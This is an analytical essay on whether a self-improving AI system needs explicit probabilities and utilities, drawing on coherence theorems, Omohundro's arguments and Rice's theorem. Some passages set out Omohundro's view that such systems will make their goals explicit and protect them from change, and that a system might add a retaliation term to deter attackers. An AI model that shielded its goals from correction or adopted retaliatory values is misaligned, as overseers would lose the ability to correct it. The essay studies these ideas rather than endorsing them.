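# Whether a self-improving AI system needs explicit probabilities and an explicit utility function

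## The question, and what "explicit" means

A self-improving system is an AI system that changes its own code, weights or design to perform better, including at making further changes. It has to choose among possible changes before it knows how they will turn out, and the standard mathematics for such choices is probability theory and expected utility theory. Some writers conclude that a self-improving system must implement both explicitly, with numbers for how likely and how desirable each outcome is and a component that combines them. Others hold that a search procedure, a benchmark or a trained network can guide the same choices without containing any such numbers.

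In a thread on LessWrong, a web forum about reasoning and AI, one commenter predicted that OpenCog, an open-source project that aims at general intelligence, would stall because its builders had not integrated probabilistic methods. Without such methods, the commenter argued, an agent could hardly improve its own core logic, because Rice's theorem limits what any procedure can decide about programs. Another commenter thought a program could do as people do and look for a plausible change, try to prove it sound, and move on if the proof takes too long. The first commenter replied that even this would require a decent sense of probability and expected utility, and that OpenCog and Soar, an older rule-based architecture, both lacked one and treated AI tasks as matters of certainty.

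One reply pointed out that OpenCog rests on a probabilistic logic, and the critic went to look at it again. In the other reply, the commenter disputed the critic's reasoning, suggesting that mildly smart random search, combined with a theorem prover with a fixed time limit and a benchmark, might produce a steady stream of useful optimisations. The probability and utility might then be implicit in the design of that one submodule. The commenter claimed only that this was possible, which is enough to show that the critic's conclusion did not follow.

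The correction about OpenCog removes one example but doesn't affect the critic's principle. The random-search proposal is an objection to the principle itself, but its strength depends on what "implicit" means.

### Probability, utility and a patch

A probability, in this debate, is a degree of belief: a number from 0 to 1 for how strongly an agent expects something, given what it knows. Bayes' rule fixes how that number should move when evidence arrives. For a hypothesis H and evidence E,

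P(H | E) = P(E | H) × P(H) / P(E),

where P(H | E) is the probability of H once E is known. A utility is a number for how much an agent values an outcome. The expected utility of an action is the sum, over its possible outcomes, of each outcome's probability times its utility, and an expected-utility maximiser picks the action with the highest sum.

Suppose a system is considering a patch to its own code. The patch has a utility of 5 if it works and −60 if it breaks the system, and leaving the code alone has a utility of 0. If p is the chance of breakage, the patch's expected utility is 5(1 − p) − 60p, or 5 − 65p. The system should reject the patch at a 10% chance of breakage, where the expected utility is −1.5, and accept it at 5%, where the expected utility is +1.75. The break-even chance is 5/65, about 7.7%.

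If the system can test a patch before deciding whether to keep it, it can use Bayes' rule to update the probability that the patch is broken. Suppose that probability starts at 10%, and that all sound patches and half of broken ones pass the test. Of all patches, 90% are sound and pass, while 5% are broken and pass. A patch that has passed is therefore broken with probability 5/95, or about 5.3%. This is below the break-even point, and the expected utility of keeping the patch has risen from −1.5 to about +1.6. A maximiser with these numbers would discard the patch if it couldn't test it, but would keep it after it passed.

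### Explicit and implicit

Information is explicit when a system stores it in a distinct representation that other parts of the system can read, use and change. It is implicit when it is present only in how a procedure behaves or how the procedure was built.

An old wall thermostat controls a room's temperature using only implicit information. A strip of two metals bends as the room cools and closes the heating circuit at 20 degrees. The device acts as if it believed the room was cold and wanted it warmer, but its "goal" is the position of an electrical contact, which no other part reads. A digital thermostat stores the number 20 in memory, where a timer program can read it and lower it to 16 at night. This makes the target explicit, but the thermostat still contains no probabilities or utilities.

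Suppose a designer works out the patch problem on paper and installs only a lookup table with two rows, one for discarding untested patches and one for keeping patches that have passed. The table contains the actions but not the 10%, the 5 or the 60 used to choose them. While the designer's assumptions hold, the table and a system that calculates will make identical choices. Then engineers add a backup that halves the damage from a broken system, from 60 to 30. When the calculating system updates that number, its break-even chance rises to 5/35, about 14.3%, which is above the 10%, so it begins to keep untested patches, while the table goes on discarding them until somebody rewrites it.

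Cognitive scientists disagree about where to draw the line between these clear cases. Steiner (2005), in *Mental Explicitness*, attributes to Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn the classical view that content is explicit when a distinct physical unit encodes it by its form, roughly as a written word does. Kirsh (1990), in *When is Information Explicitly Represented?*, instead makes explicitness depend on "how quickly information can be accessed". The phrase "the fifth root of 3125" is a less explicit way of writing 5 than the numeral, because a reader has to compute the answer. According to Steiner, Kirsh set four conditions. The system must be able to separate one symbol from another easily, identify the symbol and what it stands for trivially, and read it in constant time, that is, within a fixed bound. The fourth condition is that what the symbol explicitly encodes depends on the processes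 it sets off within such a bound. A breakage rate of 0.10 recorded in a log would meet these conditions, but a rate that the system could get only by rerunning ten thousand old tests would not, even though the information is all there.

Other philosophers, among them Andy Clark and Hugh Clapin, went further and made access the only criterion. On their view, knowledge spread over the connection weights of a neural network is explicit if the network can easily draw on it. Steiner objects that this confuses what a system could access with what it is accessing now. It also excludes representations confined to one module, which may have a definite form and real effects even though the rest of the system cannot access them. He instead requires a distinct structure whose function, at that moment, is to carry the content. Many neurons may share that function, but if exactly the same units carry several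 contents at once, none of those contents is explicit. *Explicitness with psychological ground* (1998) also defends a middle position, which keeps a structural requirement and treats explicitness as a matter of degree.

For self-improving systems, it makes sense to require both distinctness and access, because the practical question is what the system can find and change in itself. Steiner's sealed modules are an in-between case because a component may calculate with a probability that no other part of the system can access.

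Implicit information can be in several places. Cummins (1986), in *Inexplicit Information*, starts from a remark that Daniel Dennett reported. The designer of a chess program complained of a rival program, "It thinks it should get its queen out early", though nothing in the rival program stated this. Cummins shows how a program could have information without stating it. A fault-finding program that checks the capacitors only after verifying the power supply "has" the information that the power supply is fine as soon as it reaches the capacitor step, even if it keeps no record of the fact. The information is in the flow of control. Directions to a house, given as lefts and rights, fix the house's location only in combination with the actual streets, so part of the information is outside the program. Cummins also distinguishes representing a rule from executing one, using the example of a rubber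 band, which stretches when someone pulls it but does not represent a rule about stretching.

The random-search design from the LessWrong thread can accommodate all of this. If only proven patches go on to the benchmark, a patch's arrival there implies that a proof exists. A fixed time limit on the prover builds in the assumption that longer attempts are seldom worth the extra computation, and the system acts on this assumption without representing it. The benchmark's tasks determine what counts as an improvement.

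Systems that rewrite themselves raise a complication that other programs don't. Cummins points out that the file containing a chess program is data for the interpreter that runs it, and the chess program never reads it. A system that edits its own source does read it, so it can find the prover's time limit and change it. But it won't find the chance of success and the loss from waiting that would justify one limit over another.

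### Levels of description

Discussions of what a system "really" computes often mix levels that the vision scientist David Marr wanted to keep separate. The Edinburgh course notes *Marr's Levels of Analysis* illustrate these levels with his example of a cash register. The computational level is the theory of addition, with its rules about zero, order and grouping. The algorithmic level is the procedure of adding the least significant digits first and carrying when a sum exceeds 9. The implementation level is the wires and transistors. Two registers can do the same arithmetic using different procedures and different parts. In *Visual Information Processing*, Marr counted four levels instead of three, but he still separated the study of what a computation must achieve from the study of particular algorithms, mechanisms or hardware.

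Expected utility can belong to the top level alone. Many psychologists who model human inference with Bayes' rule take this position. Bechtel and Shagrir (2015) quote proponents who say that they are characterising what human inference can do and leaving specific psychological processes aside. However, *Thirty years after Marr's Vision*, the introduction to a set of papers on Marr's legacy, includes the complaint that Bayesian approaches downplay or even eliminate the algorithmic level, where one would look for explicit probabilities.

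The same distinction applies to the debate over AI design. In *Muehlhauser-Goertzel Dialogue, Part 1*, Luke Muehlhauser told Ben Goertzel, OpenCog's best-known advocate, that he drew his standard of reasoning partly from the laws of logic, probability theory and decision theory. One can judge a reasoner by those laws without having an opinion about what it should contain.

### Four claims

"A self-improving system needs probability and expected utility" can mean at least four things, each adding a requirement to the one before.

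The *behaviour claim* is that the system must act as if it maximised expected utility. The two-row table does this for the patch problem, although it contains no probabilities.

The *information claim* adds that information equivalent to probabilities and values must be recoverable from the system. The two-row table doesn't satisfy this claim, because designers with different probabilities and values could have written it. One designer might put the chance of breakage at 10% and the loss at 60. Another might put the chance at 20% and the loss at 30. For the second designer, an untested patch has an expected utility of −2 and one that has passed the test has about +1.1, which produces the same two rows. A far larger table, with rows for gains and losses of many sizes and for bets at known odds, could satisfy the information claim, because an outsider with enough rows could work back to the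 designer's probabilities and values.

But even the large table only looks things up, so it does not satisfy the *mechanism claim*, that some component must compute with probabilities and values. A sealed patch-checker that calculates 5 − 65p and outputs only "keep" or "discard" would satisfy it.

It would not meet the *architecture claim*, that the overall design must give probabilities and utilities their own explicit representations. It would meet that claim only if the planner, the learning component and whatever edits the code could all access and revise p and the 60.

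The order of the claims matters when weighing evidence. A theorem that establishes the behaviour claim doesn't support the architecture claim without a further argument about how systems can produce the behaviour. A working system with no explicit utilities refutes the architecture claim but may leave the other three intact. The LessWrong critic moved between levels without saying so. "A decent sense of probability and expected utility" requires at most a mechanism, while the complaint about what OpenCog and Soar were based on is about architecture. The random-search reply disputes that step. It accepts that probability and utility may be present in some form but denies that they need a place in the overall design.

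### Two senses of "must"

In each of the four claims, "must" can also have two meanings. A component may be necessary for the system to work, meaning that the improvements stop or go wrong without it, or necessary for the system to be safe, meaning that people cannot check or correct the system's goals without it. An engineer who can read the 60 can see that it is too low and raise it. With the table, the engineer would have to infer the problem from the system's behaviour, possibly after the damage was done. This is a reason to store the number explicitly even if the table works perfectly well. If a system with no explicit utilities repeatedly improved itself successfully, that would be strong evidence against the claim about working but almost no evidence against the claim about safety.

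Whether a self-improving system must start with explicit probabilities and an explicit utility function is a separate question from whether later versions will have them. For example, a system that begins with random search and a benchmark might, after many rounds, write a component that estimates the chance that a change will break something, since good estimates would let it skip resource-intensive tests. Self-improvement would then have produced the explicit probabilities, so finding them in a mature system would not show that the first version needed them.

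A system can also start with explicit beliefs and later replace them with rules. Cummins compares a novice and an expert faced with an appliance that won't start. The novice believes that an unplugged appliance won't start and reasons from that to checking the plug, while the expert just checks it. A system that works like the expert is faster and makes different mistakes, and it may no longer hold the belief that would explain the rule it follows. A self-improving system could compile its probabilities and utilities into rules in the same way, so if a late version lacked explicit probabilities and utilities, that would be weak evidence about whether early versions needed them.

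## Theorems about rational choice, and Omohundro's argument from them

The behaviour claim, that a self-improving system must act as if it maximised expected utility, gets most of its support from theorems about rational choice that mathematicians proved in the 1940s and 1950s. In 2007 Steve Omohundro, a computer scientist whose company was trying to build self-improving software, began using these theorems to argue for a stronger prediction, that self-improvement would lead systems of every design to represent their goals explicitly as utility functions.

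### Three theorems

A lottery, in this theory, is a list of possible outcomes with a known probability for each. Write X ≽ Y when an agent likes lottery X at least as much as lottery Y, and X ≻ Y when it strictly prefers X. The expression pX + (1 − p)Z stands for a lottery that yields X with probability p and Z otherwise. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern's theorem of 1944 uses four axioms, which Thornley (2023), in *There are no coherence theorems*, sets out along these lines:

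- *Completeness.* For all X and Y, X ≽ Y or Y ≽ X. The agent can rank any two lotteries, if only as equals.
- *Transitivity.* If X ≽ Y and Y ≽ Z, then X ≽ Z.
- *Independence.* If X ≻ Y, then pX + (1 − p)Z ≻ pY + (1 − p)Z, for every Z and every p strictly between 0 and 1. Mixing the same third lottery into both sides leaves the preference as it was.
- *Continuity.* If X ≻ Y ≻ Z, there are p and q strictly between 0 and 1 such that pX + (1 − p)Z ≻ Y ≻ qX + (1 − q)Z. The agent will risk the worst result for a high enough chance of the best, but not for too low a chance.

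An agent's preferences satisfy all four axioms if and only if there is a utility function u on outcomes such that

X ≽ Y exactly when Σ P_X(o) u(o) ≥ Σ P_Y(o) u(o),

where the sums run over outcomes o, and P_X(o) is the probability of o under X. The preferences determine u except for its zero point and its unit.

The patch example from the previous section shows how an observer can work out a system's utilities from its choices, without inspecting its program. Suppose the system accepts patches whose known chance of breaking it is below 7.7% and refuses riskier ones. The observer assigns a utility of 0 to a broken system and 1 to a working patch. The utility of leaving the code alone is then the chance of success at which the system is indifferent between accepting and refusing a patch, which is 60/65, or about 0.923. These utilities are the earlier values of −60, 5 and 0 on another scale.

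Von Neumann and Morgenstern took the probabilities as given. In 1954 Leonard Savage derived them from preferences as well. In his framework an act f assigns an outcome f(s) to each possible state of the world s. Savage kept completeness and transitivity and added further axioms, among them the sure-thing principle, which is that a comparison of two acts ignores the states in which both have the same outcome. If an agent's preferences among acts satisfy his axioms, there are a probability function P and a utility function u such that

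f ≽ g exactly when Σ P(s) u(f(s)) ≥ Σ P(s) u(g(s)),

with the sums running over states. (Savage's axioms require infinitely many states, so the full version has an integral in place of each sum.) The probabilities come from choices between bets. Suppose a system would rather win a prize if the patch breaks than if four fair coins all land heads, which has a chance of 6.25%. But it would rather bet on three coins all landing heads, at 12.5%, than on the patch breaking. Its probability of breakage then lies between those two figures, and bets on longer runs of coins would narrow the range.

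The statistician Abraham Wald started from policies instead of preferences. A policy δ fixes an action δ(x) for each observation x. Its value in state s is

V(s, δ) = Σ P(x | s) u(s, δ(x)),

summed over observations. One policy dominates another if it does at least as well in every state and better in at least one. Wald's complete class theorem has several versions. In the simplest, there are finitely many states, observations and actions, and policies may randomise. A policy is then undominated if and only if there is a prior probability π, positive for every state, for which the policy maximises Σ π(s) V(s, δ).

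With the patch, there are two states (sound and broken) and two observations (pass and fail). All sound patches and half of broken ones pass the test, so the four policies that don't randomise have these values:

| Policy | Value if the patch is sound | Value if it is broken |
|---|---|---|
| Keep no patches | 0 | 0 |
| Keep patches that pass | 5 | −30 |
| Keep all patches | 5 | −60 |
| Keep patches that fail | 0 | −30 |

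Keeping patches that pass dominates keeping all patches, because its value is the same if the patch is sound and higher if it is broken. Keeping no patches dominates keeping those that fail. The two remaining policies are undominated, and each is best for some prior. If p is the prior chance that a patch is broken, keeping patches that pass has an expected utility of 5 − 35p, which beats keeping none whenever p is below 1/7 (about 14.3%).

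The two-row lookup table from the previous section keeps only patches that pass. By Wald's theorem, some prior fits the table. Any prior between 0 and 14.3% fits, but the table contains none of these. The theorem takes the utilities 5 and −60 as given rather than deriving them from the table's behaviour.

In his *Stanford Computer Systems Colloquium Talk*, Omohundro (2007) described the theorem as one about agents that behave "as if" they maximise expected utility. Bales (2023), in *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?*, distinguishes two readings of the prediction that advanced AI will maximise expected utility. The stronger reading is that the system calculates with explicit probabilities and utilities, and the weaker is that an observer can model it as though it did. Bales adopts the weaker reading because it is enough for predicting behaviour.

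The theorems support at most the weaker claim, about behaviour, and only for agents that satisfy their axioms. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem lets an observer recover utilities from an agent's preferences about lotteries, and Savage's lets an observer recover both utilities and probabilities from its preferences about acts. But the theorems assume that the agent has settled preferences about every lottery or act, and they don't show that a working system would.

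### Three cities

Omohundro (2007), in *Transcript of Singularity Summit Talk*, conceded that it would be hard to argue that a system that had evolved in some complicated way should satisfy the axioms of rational choice. He thought it more convincing to show that violating the axioms leads a system to use up resources with no benefit by its own standards. He called these ways of wasting resources vulnerabilities.

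Omohundro's standard example is a loop of preferences. In the version in *AGI-08 Talk* (Omohundro 2009), the transcript of a talk he gave in March 2008, an agent prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago, and Chicago to Memphis. If each journey costs $100 and the agent considers each move worth the fare, it will go from Chicago to New York, then to Memphis, then back to Chicago, ending up $300 poorer. With $3,000 it can make ten such circuits. No utility function fits these preferences, because it would require u(Memphis) > u(New York) > u(Chicago) > u(Memphis), which is impossible.

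Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, turned this kind of loss into a small theorem in a reply to Thornley. Let A(i, j) be the amount an agent would pay to move from situation i to situation j, where a negative amount means that someone would have to pay the agent. Suppose that the payments around a closed loop of moves never add up to more than zero. Then if A(i, j) and A(j, k) are both positive, A(k, i) must be negative, since otherwise the three moves would form a loop with a positive total. For example, an agent that would pay $100 to go from Chicago to New York and $100 to go on to Memphis must demand at least $200 to return to Chicago. Thornley accepted the theorem but pointed out that it rules out only cycles, which is much less than the four axioms require.

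Omohundro also gave a reason to expect self-improving systems to remove vulnerabilities that animals keep. In his Singularity Summit talk, he described a male bird that attacked its own reflection in a car bumper for hours and returned every day for a month. Natural selection would correct this only if birds often met such bumpers. A self-improving system can look for weaknesses in its own preferences before anything has exploited them. Omohundro argued that removing these weaknesses brings the system closer to the rational agent of economics, whether it began as a neural network, a theorem prover or an evolutionary algorithm.

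### From a buried goal to a stated one

The argument so far is about behaviour, but Omohundro's further step concerns how the system represents its goals. In *The nature of self-improving artificial intelligence* (2007), he claimed that self-improvement makes systems converge on an architecture that comes from von Neumann's work on economics. In the Singularity Summit talk, he described this architecture as having a utility function for preferences and a probability distribution for beliefs, which are represented separately and used differently.

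Omohundro gave the clearest version of the reasoning in his 2008 talk. Builders may at first leave a system's goals "buried, encoded in an algorithm". If the system can predict the effects of its actions, it can work out that future versions of itself will also modify themselves. A change that speeds up the system benefits it from then on, but a change that slightly alters its goals makes everything it does afterwards worse by its present standards. Omohundro concluded that the system should make its goals very clear before it changes anything. Omohundro (2008), the paper behind the talk, adds that modifications are unlikely to preserve objectives that are only implicit in a complex circuit or program.

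Goals can be stated clearly without a utility function, but Omohundro argued that a system whose goals conflict needs one. If a chess-playing system is also meant to play checkers, it has to decide at each moment which game to play, so it needs some way to weigh one against the other. A utility function provides those weights, and the expected utility theorem gives the rule for using them under uncertainty. In the talk, he said it was critical that the system represent this function explicitly and protect it.

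The theorems therefore enter the argument only near the end. They describe the form a goal should take for an agent that ranks all its options and wants to avoid certain losses, but they do not give the reason for writing the goal down. Omohundro also treats the separation between beliefs and values as a feature of the architecture, whereas in the theorems it is a feature of the observer's description. The two-row table, for example, combines beliefs and values in the single word "keep".

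### The premises the theorems do not supply

The system must be able to predict what its changes to itself will do and that its successors will make changes too. None of the axioms requires this, because a fixed lookup table can make choices that satisfy them without predicting anything.

In *Why would an AI try to figure out its goals?*, a LessWrong discussion of Omohundro's 2008 paper, one commenter objected that chess programs have a simple goal and play better than any human, yet show none of the self-protective behaviour that Omohundro attributes to a chess robot. The commenter thought this would be true even with unlimited computing power. Others replied that chess programs cannot represent anything outside the board, and that Omohundro meant systems with general intelligence. The reply is fair, but it limits Omohundro's argument to systems that already model the world and themselves.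 A self-improving system that tests random patches against a benchmark may have no such model, at least in its early versions.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI theorist whose essays did much to popularise arguments from these theorems, allowed for an early stage of this kind. At the start of the same discussion, he described an AI that first improves itself haphazardly, and whose values drift somewhat as it does. Once it is capable enough to make guaranteed improvements, its values stay fixed. On this account, self-improvement could produce explicit goals.

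The argument for stable goals assumes that the system assesses its successors by its present goals, and that those goals are at risk as long as they remain implicit. The person who started the discussion doubted both assumptions. In their view, a program built from "shallow insights", whose choices people happen to interpret as goal-directed, has no particular reason to stabilise those goals and could go on acting semi-haphazardly however much computing power it had.

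One commenter answered by defining an agent as something whose actions steer the future towards certain goals. An agent's own successors are among the easiest parts of the future for it to steer, so if they pursued different goals, the original would not have been an agent with the original goals. Another commenter pointed out that this does not make the goals explicit. Similarly, one can construct a composite number without specifying its factors. The first commenter agreed that the successor's goals only have to be close enough to the original's, and that nobody has to state them.

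A system can preserve a goal without stating it. It can copy the relevant part of its code unchanged into every successor, or require every successor to pass a benchmark that no version may edit. These methods work best while circumstances stay the same. For example, a successor that inherited only the two-row table could not work out a new policy after engineers added the backup. Omohundro's premise is therefore most plausible for systems whose successors will face trade-offs that the original rules do not cover, and less plausible for a system that only gets faster at solving the same kind of problem.

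Omohundro allowed exceptions to the idea that systems will keep their goals. One was an odd utility function that values its own stored contents being zero, which a system could satisfy best by overwriting the function with zeros. A system might also change its goals to deter attackers, by adding a term that values retaliation, even when retaliating harms the system, and showing it to possible attackers so that they believe the threat.

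Omohundro expected systems to remove their irrationalities only if doing so was "not too expensive in terms of resources". He also noted that a system might delete parts of its utility function if they took up significant storage space and it did not expect to use them, though he thought this unlikely.

By 2012 he had given cost a much larger place. He now described a designer, or "shaper", with unlimited computing power, a utility function U and a probability distribution P, who has to build a system from a class C of limited machines. The machine starts in a state x₁ and moves to a new state with each sensation, according to a transition function T. In each state x it takes the action A(x). The shaper picks the A and T from C that maximise

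Σ U(S₁, …, S_N) × P(S₁, …, S_N | A(x₁), …, A(x_N)),

summed over all possible sequences of sensations S₁ to S_N.

The utility function U and the probabilities P belong to the shaper. The machine has only states, transitions and actions, and with a small computing budget it may be very simple. If the reward is always at the left end of a line, the best machine moves left every time and ignores its senses. With a slightly larger budget, the best machine for some tasks is a table that maps sensations to actions. Learning, models of the world and reasoning about one's own reasoning become worthwhile only as the budget grows further, and the full calculation of expected utility becomes worthwhile last.

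In this model, a system without an explicit utility function can be the best that limited resources allow, even by the standards of a perfect expected-utility maximiser. This bears directly on the claim that every design converges on an explicit utility function. Omohundro counted self-improving systems as shapers because they shape their own successors, and the shaper in his model has an explicit U and P. But he introduced an ideal shaper to define the best limited machine, and he remarked that effective shapers can be computationally simpler than the systems they shape. Evolution, one of his examples of a shaper, stores no utility function, yet it produced animals that reason about the future.

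### Preferences with gaps

Yudkowsky has defended the link between competence and expected utility without relying on Omohundro's argument about successors. In passages that Thornley quotes, he describes a large family of results, each starting from a different kind of self-defeating behaviour, such as paying to flip a switch and paying again to flip it back. He argues that the choices of an agent that avoids all of these behaviours will fit some set of probabilities and utilities. He thinks it is significant that no rival theory has comparable support from so many directions. He also criticises people who learn the theory and then propose an agent that is good at optimising but "doesn't use these explicit expected utilities". He thinks they have mistaken a notation for the structure that makes an agent effective, which would be there under any notation. This argument supports the behaviour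 claim, and perhaps the mechanism claim, but not the architecture claim.

Thornley objects that no theorem in the family establishes the result. He uses "coherence theorem" to mean a theorem stating that an agent is liable to choose dominated strategies unless an observer can represent it as maximising expected utility. The theorems of von Neumann and Morgenstern and of Savage don't refer to dominated strategies. "Dutch book" arguments do show that an agent whose degrees of belief violate the laws of probability will accept bets that guarantee a loss, but they constrain only its beliefs, not its preferences. The complete class theorem concerns domination, but it applies only to agents whose preferences are already complete and transitive. Thornley traces the mistake to Omohundro's 2007 paper, which in his reading overlooked completeness and continuity and mistook the absence of cycles for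 transitivity.

Completeness matters most here. Someone may have no preference between a Fabergé egg and a long-lost wedding album. If they were indifferent, adding a dollar to the egg would make them prefer it. For many people it wouldn't, and Thornley calls this kind of missing preference a preferential gap. No utility function can represent it, because u(album) would have to equal both u(egg) and u(egg plus a dollar). Bales, Cohen and Handfield, in *Decision theory for agents with incomplete preferences*, note that such preferences are ubiquitous in ordinary life, although standard theory treats them as irrational, and argue for revising the theory.

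A self-improving system could have a gap of this kind between speed and accuracy. Suppose it runs version A, which is fast. Version B is slower but more accurate, and the system has no rule for how much speed to give up for accuracy. Version A− is the same as A but slightly slower, so the system prefers A to A−. The system may replace A with B, since it doesn't prefer A to B. It may then replace B with A−, since it doesn't prefer B to A−. It would then have exchanged A for a version it considers worse. A series of trades that leaves an agent worse off by its own standards is called a money pump.

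Thornley answers with a rule that an agent never chooses an option it strictly disprefers to one it previously turned down. After giving up A, the system refuses A− and keeps B. This doesn't go against its preferences, because it never preferred A− to B. Thornley shows that the rule never requires an agent to act against its preferences if its strict preferences are transitive, it knows which trades are coming, and it can predict its own later choices. For the self-improving system, the rule would mean keeping a record of rejected versions and never adopting one that is worse than any of them. It needs that record and its separate rankings for speed and accuracy, but not a number that combines them.

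Gaps can also cause missed opportunities. Suppose the system could switch from A to B, and then from B to A+, an improved form of A. If it accepts only changes that are at least as good in every respect, it will refuse B because B is slower, and it will never reach A+. The loss comes from considering one step at a time, so the system can avoid it without adopting an exchange rate to fill the gap. If it compares whole plans, it can rule out staying with A because A+ is within reach.

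Shah thought Thornley's title was misleading. He replied that every theorem has assumptions and that nobody should expect a summary in English to list them all, but he agreed with Thornley about what the theorems establish. His own objection was that such theorems start from an agent that has preferences, so they can't show that a system must have any. Bales suspects that the money pump for completeness succeeds when the aim is only to model behaviour, but he leaves the question open.

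Bales finds a bigger gap in the case for continuity, for which no one has produced an argument from sure loss. Consider a system that refuses every patch with any chance of breaking it and accepts only patches it has proved safe. It prefers a working patch to its present code, and its present code to a broken system, but no probability of success below 1 will make it take the risk, so its preferences violate continuity. The system may pay a fixed price to avoid smaller and smaller risks, which Bales calls quasi-exploitation, but nobody can offer it trades that guarantee a loss. To follow its rule, it must distinguish proved patches from unproved ones, but it doesn't need numerical probabilities. It may reject many useful patches, but that objection is different from the one about driving in circles.

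### Whether coherence predicts or pays

Shah's best-known criticism of the behaviour claim, from 2018, is that any behaviour maximises some utility function. Not all behaviour is goal-directed, so the fact that a system's behaviour maximises a utility function does not show that the system has goals in the ordinary sense. *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior* summarises this criticism.

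Bales illustrates the point with an agent that pays a penny to swap an apple for a banana, another to swap the banana for a carrot, and a third to swap the carrot for the original apple. Although these trades look circular, like the journey of Omohundro's traveller, an observer can describe each one as maximising utility by supposing that the agent valued a banana above an apple at the first trade, a carrot above a banana at the second, and an apple above a carrot at the third. A commenter in the LessWrong discussion made the same point about a leaf in the wind, which one can describe as maximising its obedience to the laws of physics.

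In reply, the *Comment* accepts Shah's argument as sound but holds that it misses an important connection between satisfying the axioms and being goal-directed. Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, argues that coherence arguments may discourage behaviour that they permit. Another reply is to restrict what counts as an outcome. If only the agent's final fruit and money matter, the agent has simply lost three pennies after the three swaps. Bales recommends adding restrictions of this sort, for instance by arguing that successful systems will tend to have fairly simple utility functions. The claim about behaviour then has content, but that content comes from assumptions about what the system values, which a theorem that accepts any utility function can't supply.

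Even for a system with definite goals, full coherence may not be worth the effort. An agent loses money through circular preferences only if someone finds and can exploit them, or if events happen to lead the agent around the circle. Bales observes that people who take advantage of others usually lie to them, threaten them or know more than they do, and satisfying the axioms doesn't protect against that. Many company boards operate in highly competitive markets and still decide by majority vote, which can produce cycles. Suppose a board has three members, Alice, Bob and Carol. If Alice and Bob prefer X to Y, Bob and Carol prefer Y to Z, and Carol and Alice prefer Z to X, the board will vote for X over Y, Y over Z and Z over X, although each member's preferences may be consistent.

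Coherence also takes computation, and effort that could have gone into other improvements. Bales doubts that the benefits outweigh these drawbacks. He expects at most some pressure to approximate an expected-utility maximiser, especially in common situations and those where exploitation is a serious risk. He also thinks it is unclear whether AI systems will modify themselves to avoid exploitation.

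He identifies a further problem with removing circular preferences, which creates a difficulty within Omohundro's own argument. Suppose the traveller between the three cities is a self-improving system designing its successor. To remove the cycle, it must reverse one of its preferences in the successor, say the one for Chicago over Memphis. The successor will then pay to travel from Chicago to Memphis. By the present system's standards, the successor is paying to get to a worse place, and the present system has arranged this loss itself. Omohundro expected a self-improving system to eliminate circular preferences and also to pass on its present goals to its successors, but a system whose present preferences are circular can't do both.

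## What can be proved about a program's own changes

OpenCog's critic on LessWrong argued from Rice's theorem, not from theorems about rational choice, that a self-improving system needs a sense of probability and expected utility. Whether that follows depends on which changes the system considers and what it does with a change it can prove neither sound nor broken.

### Rice's theorem

Henry Gordon Rice proved the theorem in his 1951 doctoral dissertation. It concerns properties of what programs do, such as returning the square of every number they receive, rather than properties of their text. Such a property is trivial if all programs have it or none do. Rice showed that for any non-trivial property of this kind, no procedure can correctly determine for every program whether the program has it.

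The proof uses the halting problem, which Alan Turing showed to be undecidable in the 1930s. Suppose a procedure H could determine, for any program and input, whether the program eventually stops. Someone could then write a program D that reads the text of any program, uses H to find out whether that program would stop when given its own text, and does the opposite. Given its own text, D would stop if H's answer was that it runs forever, and run forever if H's answer was that it stops. H's answer would be wrong either way, so H cannot exist.

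To get from there to Rice's theorem, take a program that looks up entries in a sorted list. Suppose a procedure Q could recognise every program that does this correctly. For any program a and input i, one can write a program t that first runs a on i, ignores the result, and then does the lookup in a way known to be correct. If a stops on i, t is a correct lookup program. If a runs for ever, t never returns anything. Q's verdict on t would therefore settle whether a stops on i, which no procedure can do in general. The same construction works for any non-trivial property, with a program that has the property in place of the lookup. (If programs that never return anything happen to have the property, the argument uses its opposite.)

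An improvement usually has to be faster as well as correct, and Rice's theorem does not cover speed. But t can be adapted. Suppose the present code uses linear search, which compares the wanted entry with each item in turn, and t runs a on i and then uses a quicker method. If a stops after k steps, t takes k extra steps on every lookup, but on long enough lists the quicker method saves more than that. So t is a correct replacement that is faster on long lists exactly if a stops on i. Therefore no procedure can decide, for every possible rewrite, whether it is an improvement in this sense.

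### A rewrite with a short proof

This result rules out a single procedure that is right about all programs, but it doesn't make any particular rewrite hard to prove. The quicker method in the example could be binary search, which compares the wanted entry with the middle item, discards the half that cannot contain it, and repeats this with the rest. In a list of a million items, linear search may need a million comparisons and binary search at most 20.

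The proof that binary search works takes a few lines. The program keeps a range of positions that must contain the entry if the entry is in the list. This is true at the start because the range covers the whole list. It stays true after each comparison because, in a sorted list, an entry larger than the middle item cannot come before it, and a smaller one cannot come after it. Each comparison also removes at least half of the range, so the search ends either at the entry or with an empty range, in which case the entry isn't in the list.

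A system that made this change would have to check that the rest of the program keeps the list sorted. It would also have to check that the rest of the program works with either copy of an entry that occurs twice, because linear search returns the first copy while binary search may return the second.

Undecidability still allows a procedure that is right whenever it answers but sometimes gives no answer, such as a theorem prover with a time limit. The prover can accept binary search and give no verdict on t when nobody knows whether a stops. The theorem does not establish how many of the rewrites a system would actually consider are like t, and a system can reduce their number by generating only candidates that come with proofs. Similarly, the compiler for a statically typed language rejects every program that its type rules cannot clear, including some that would have run without error,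 and programmers write code that it accepts.

Jürgen Schmidhuber, a computer scientist whose own design is discussed below, also thinks people overrate the practical importance of Rice's theorem. In *Gödel Machines* (2003), he concedes that the only provable improvements may be trivial in the theorem's extreme sense, but argues that computer scientists prove many results that are trivial in this sense and still consider them important. He adds that the theorem is about functions with infinitely many possible inputs, whereas a real machine will encounter a limited number of events in its lifetime.

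Yampolskiy (2015) is more pessimistic about self-improvement in general, but in *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software* he considers Rice's theorem a problem for systems that search through arbitrary programs, not for programs designed with a specific goal in mind. For designed programs, he thinks it is hard to determine what counts as an improvement, since a change may make a system better at chess and worse at poker.

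This difficulty arises even when a program replaces linear search with binary search. Suppose one step of binary search takes as long as three steps of linear search. In a list of 8 items, linear search finds an entry in 4.5 steps on average, while binary search can need 4 steps, which take as long as 12 linear steps. In a list of 1,000 items, linear search averages 500.5 steps, while binary search needs at most 10, which take as long as 30 linear steps. If a share q of lookups use the long list and the rest use the short one, the change is sure to save time on average when 470.5q is greater than 7.5(1 − q), which means q is above about 1.6%. No proof about the code can establish q, because it depends on what users do.

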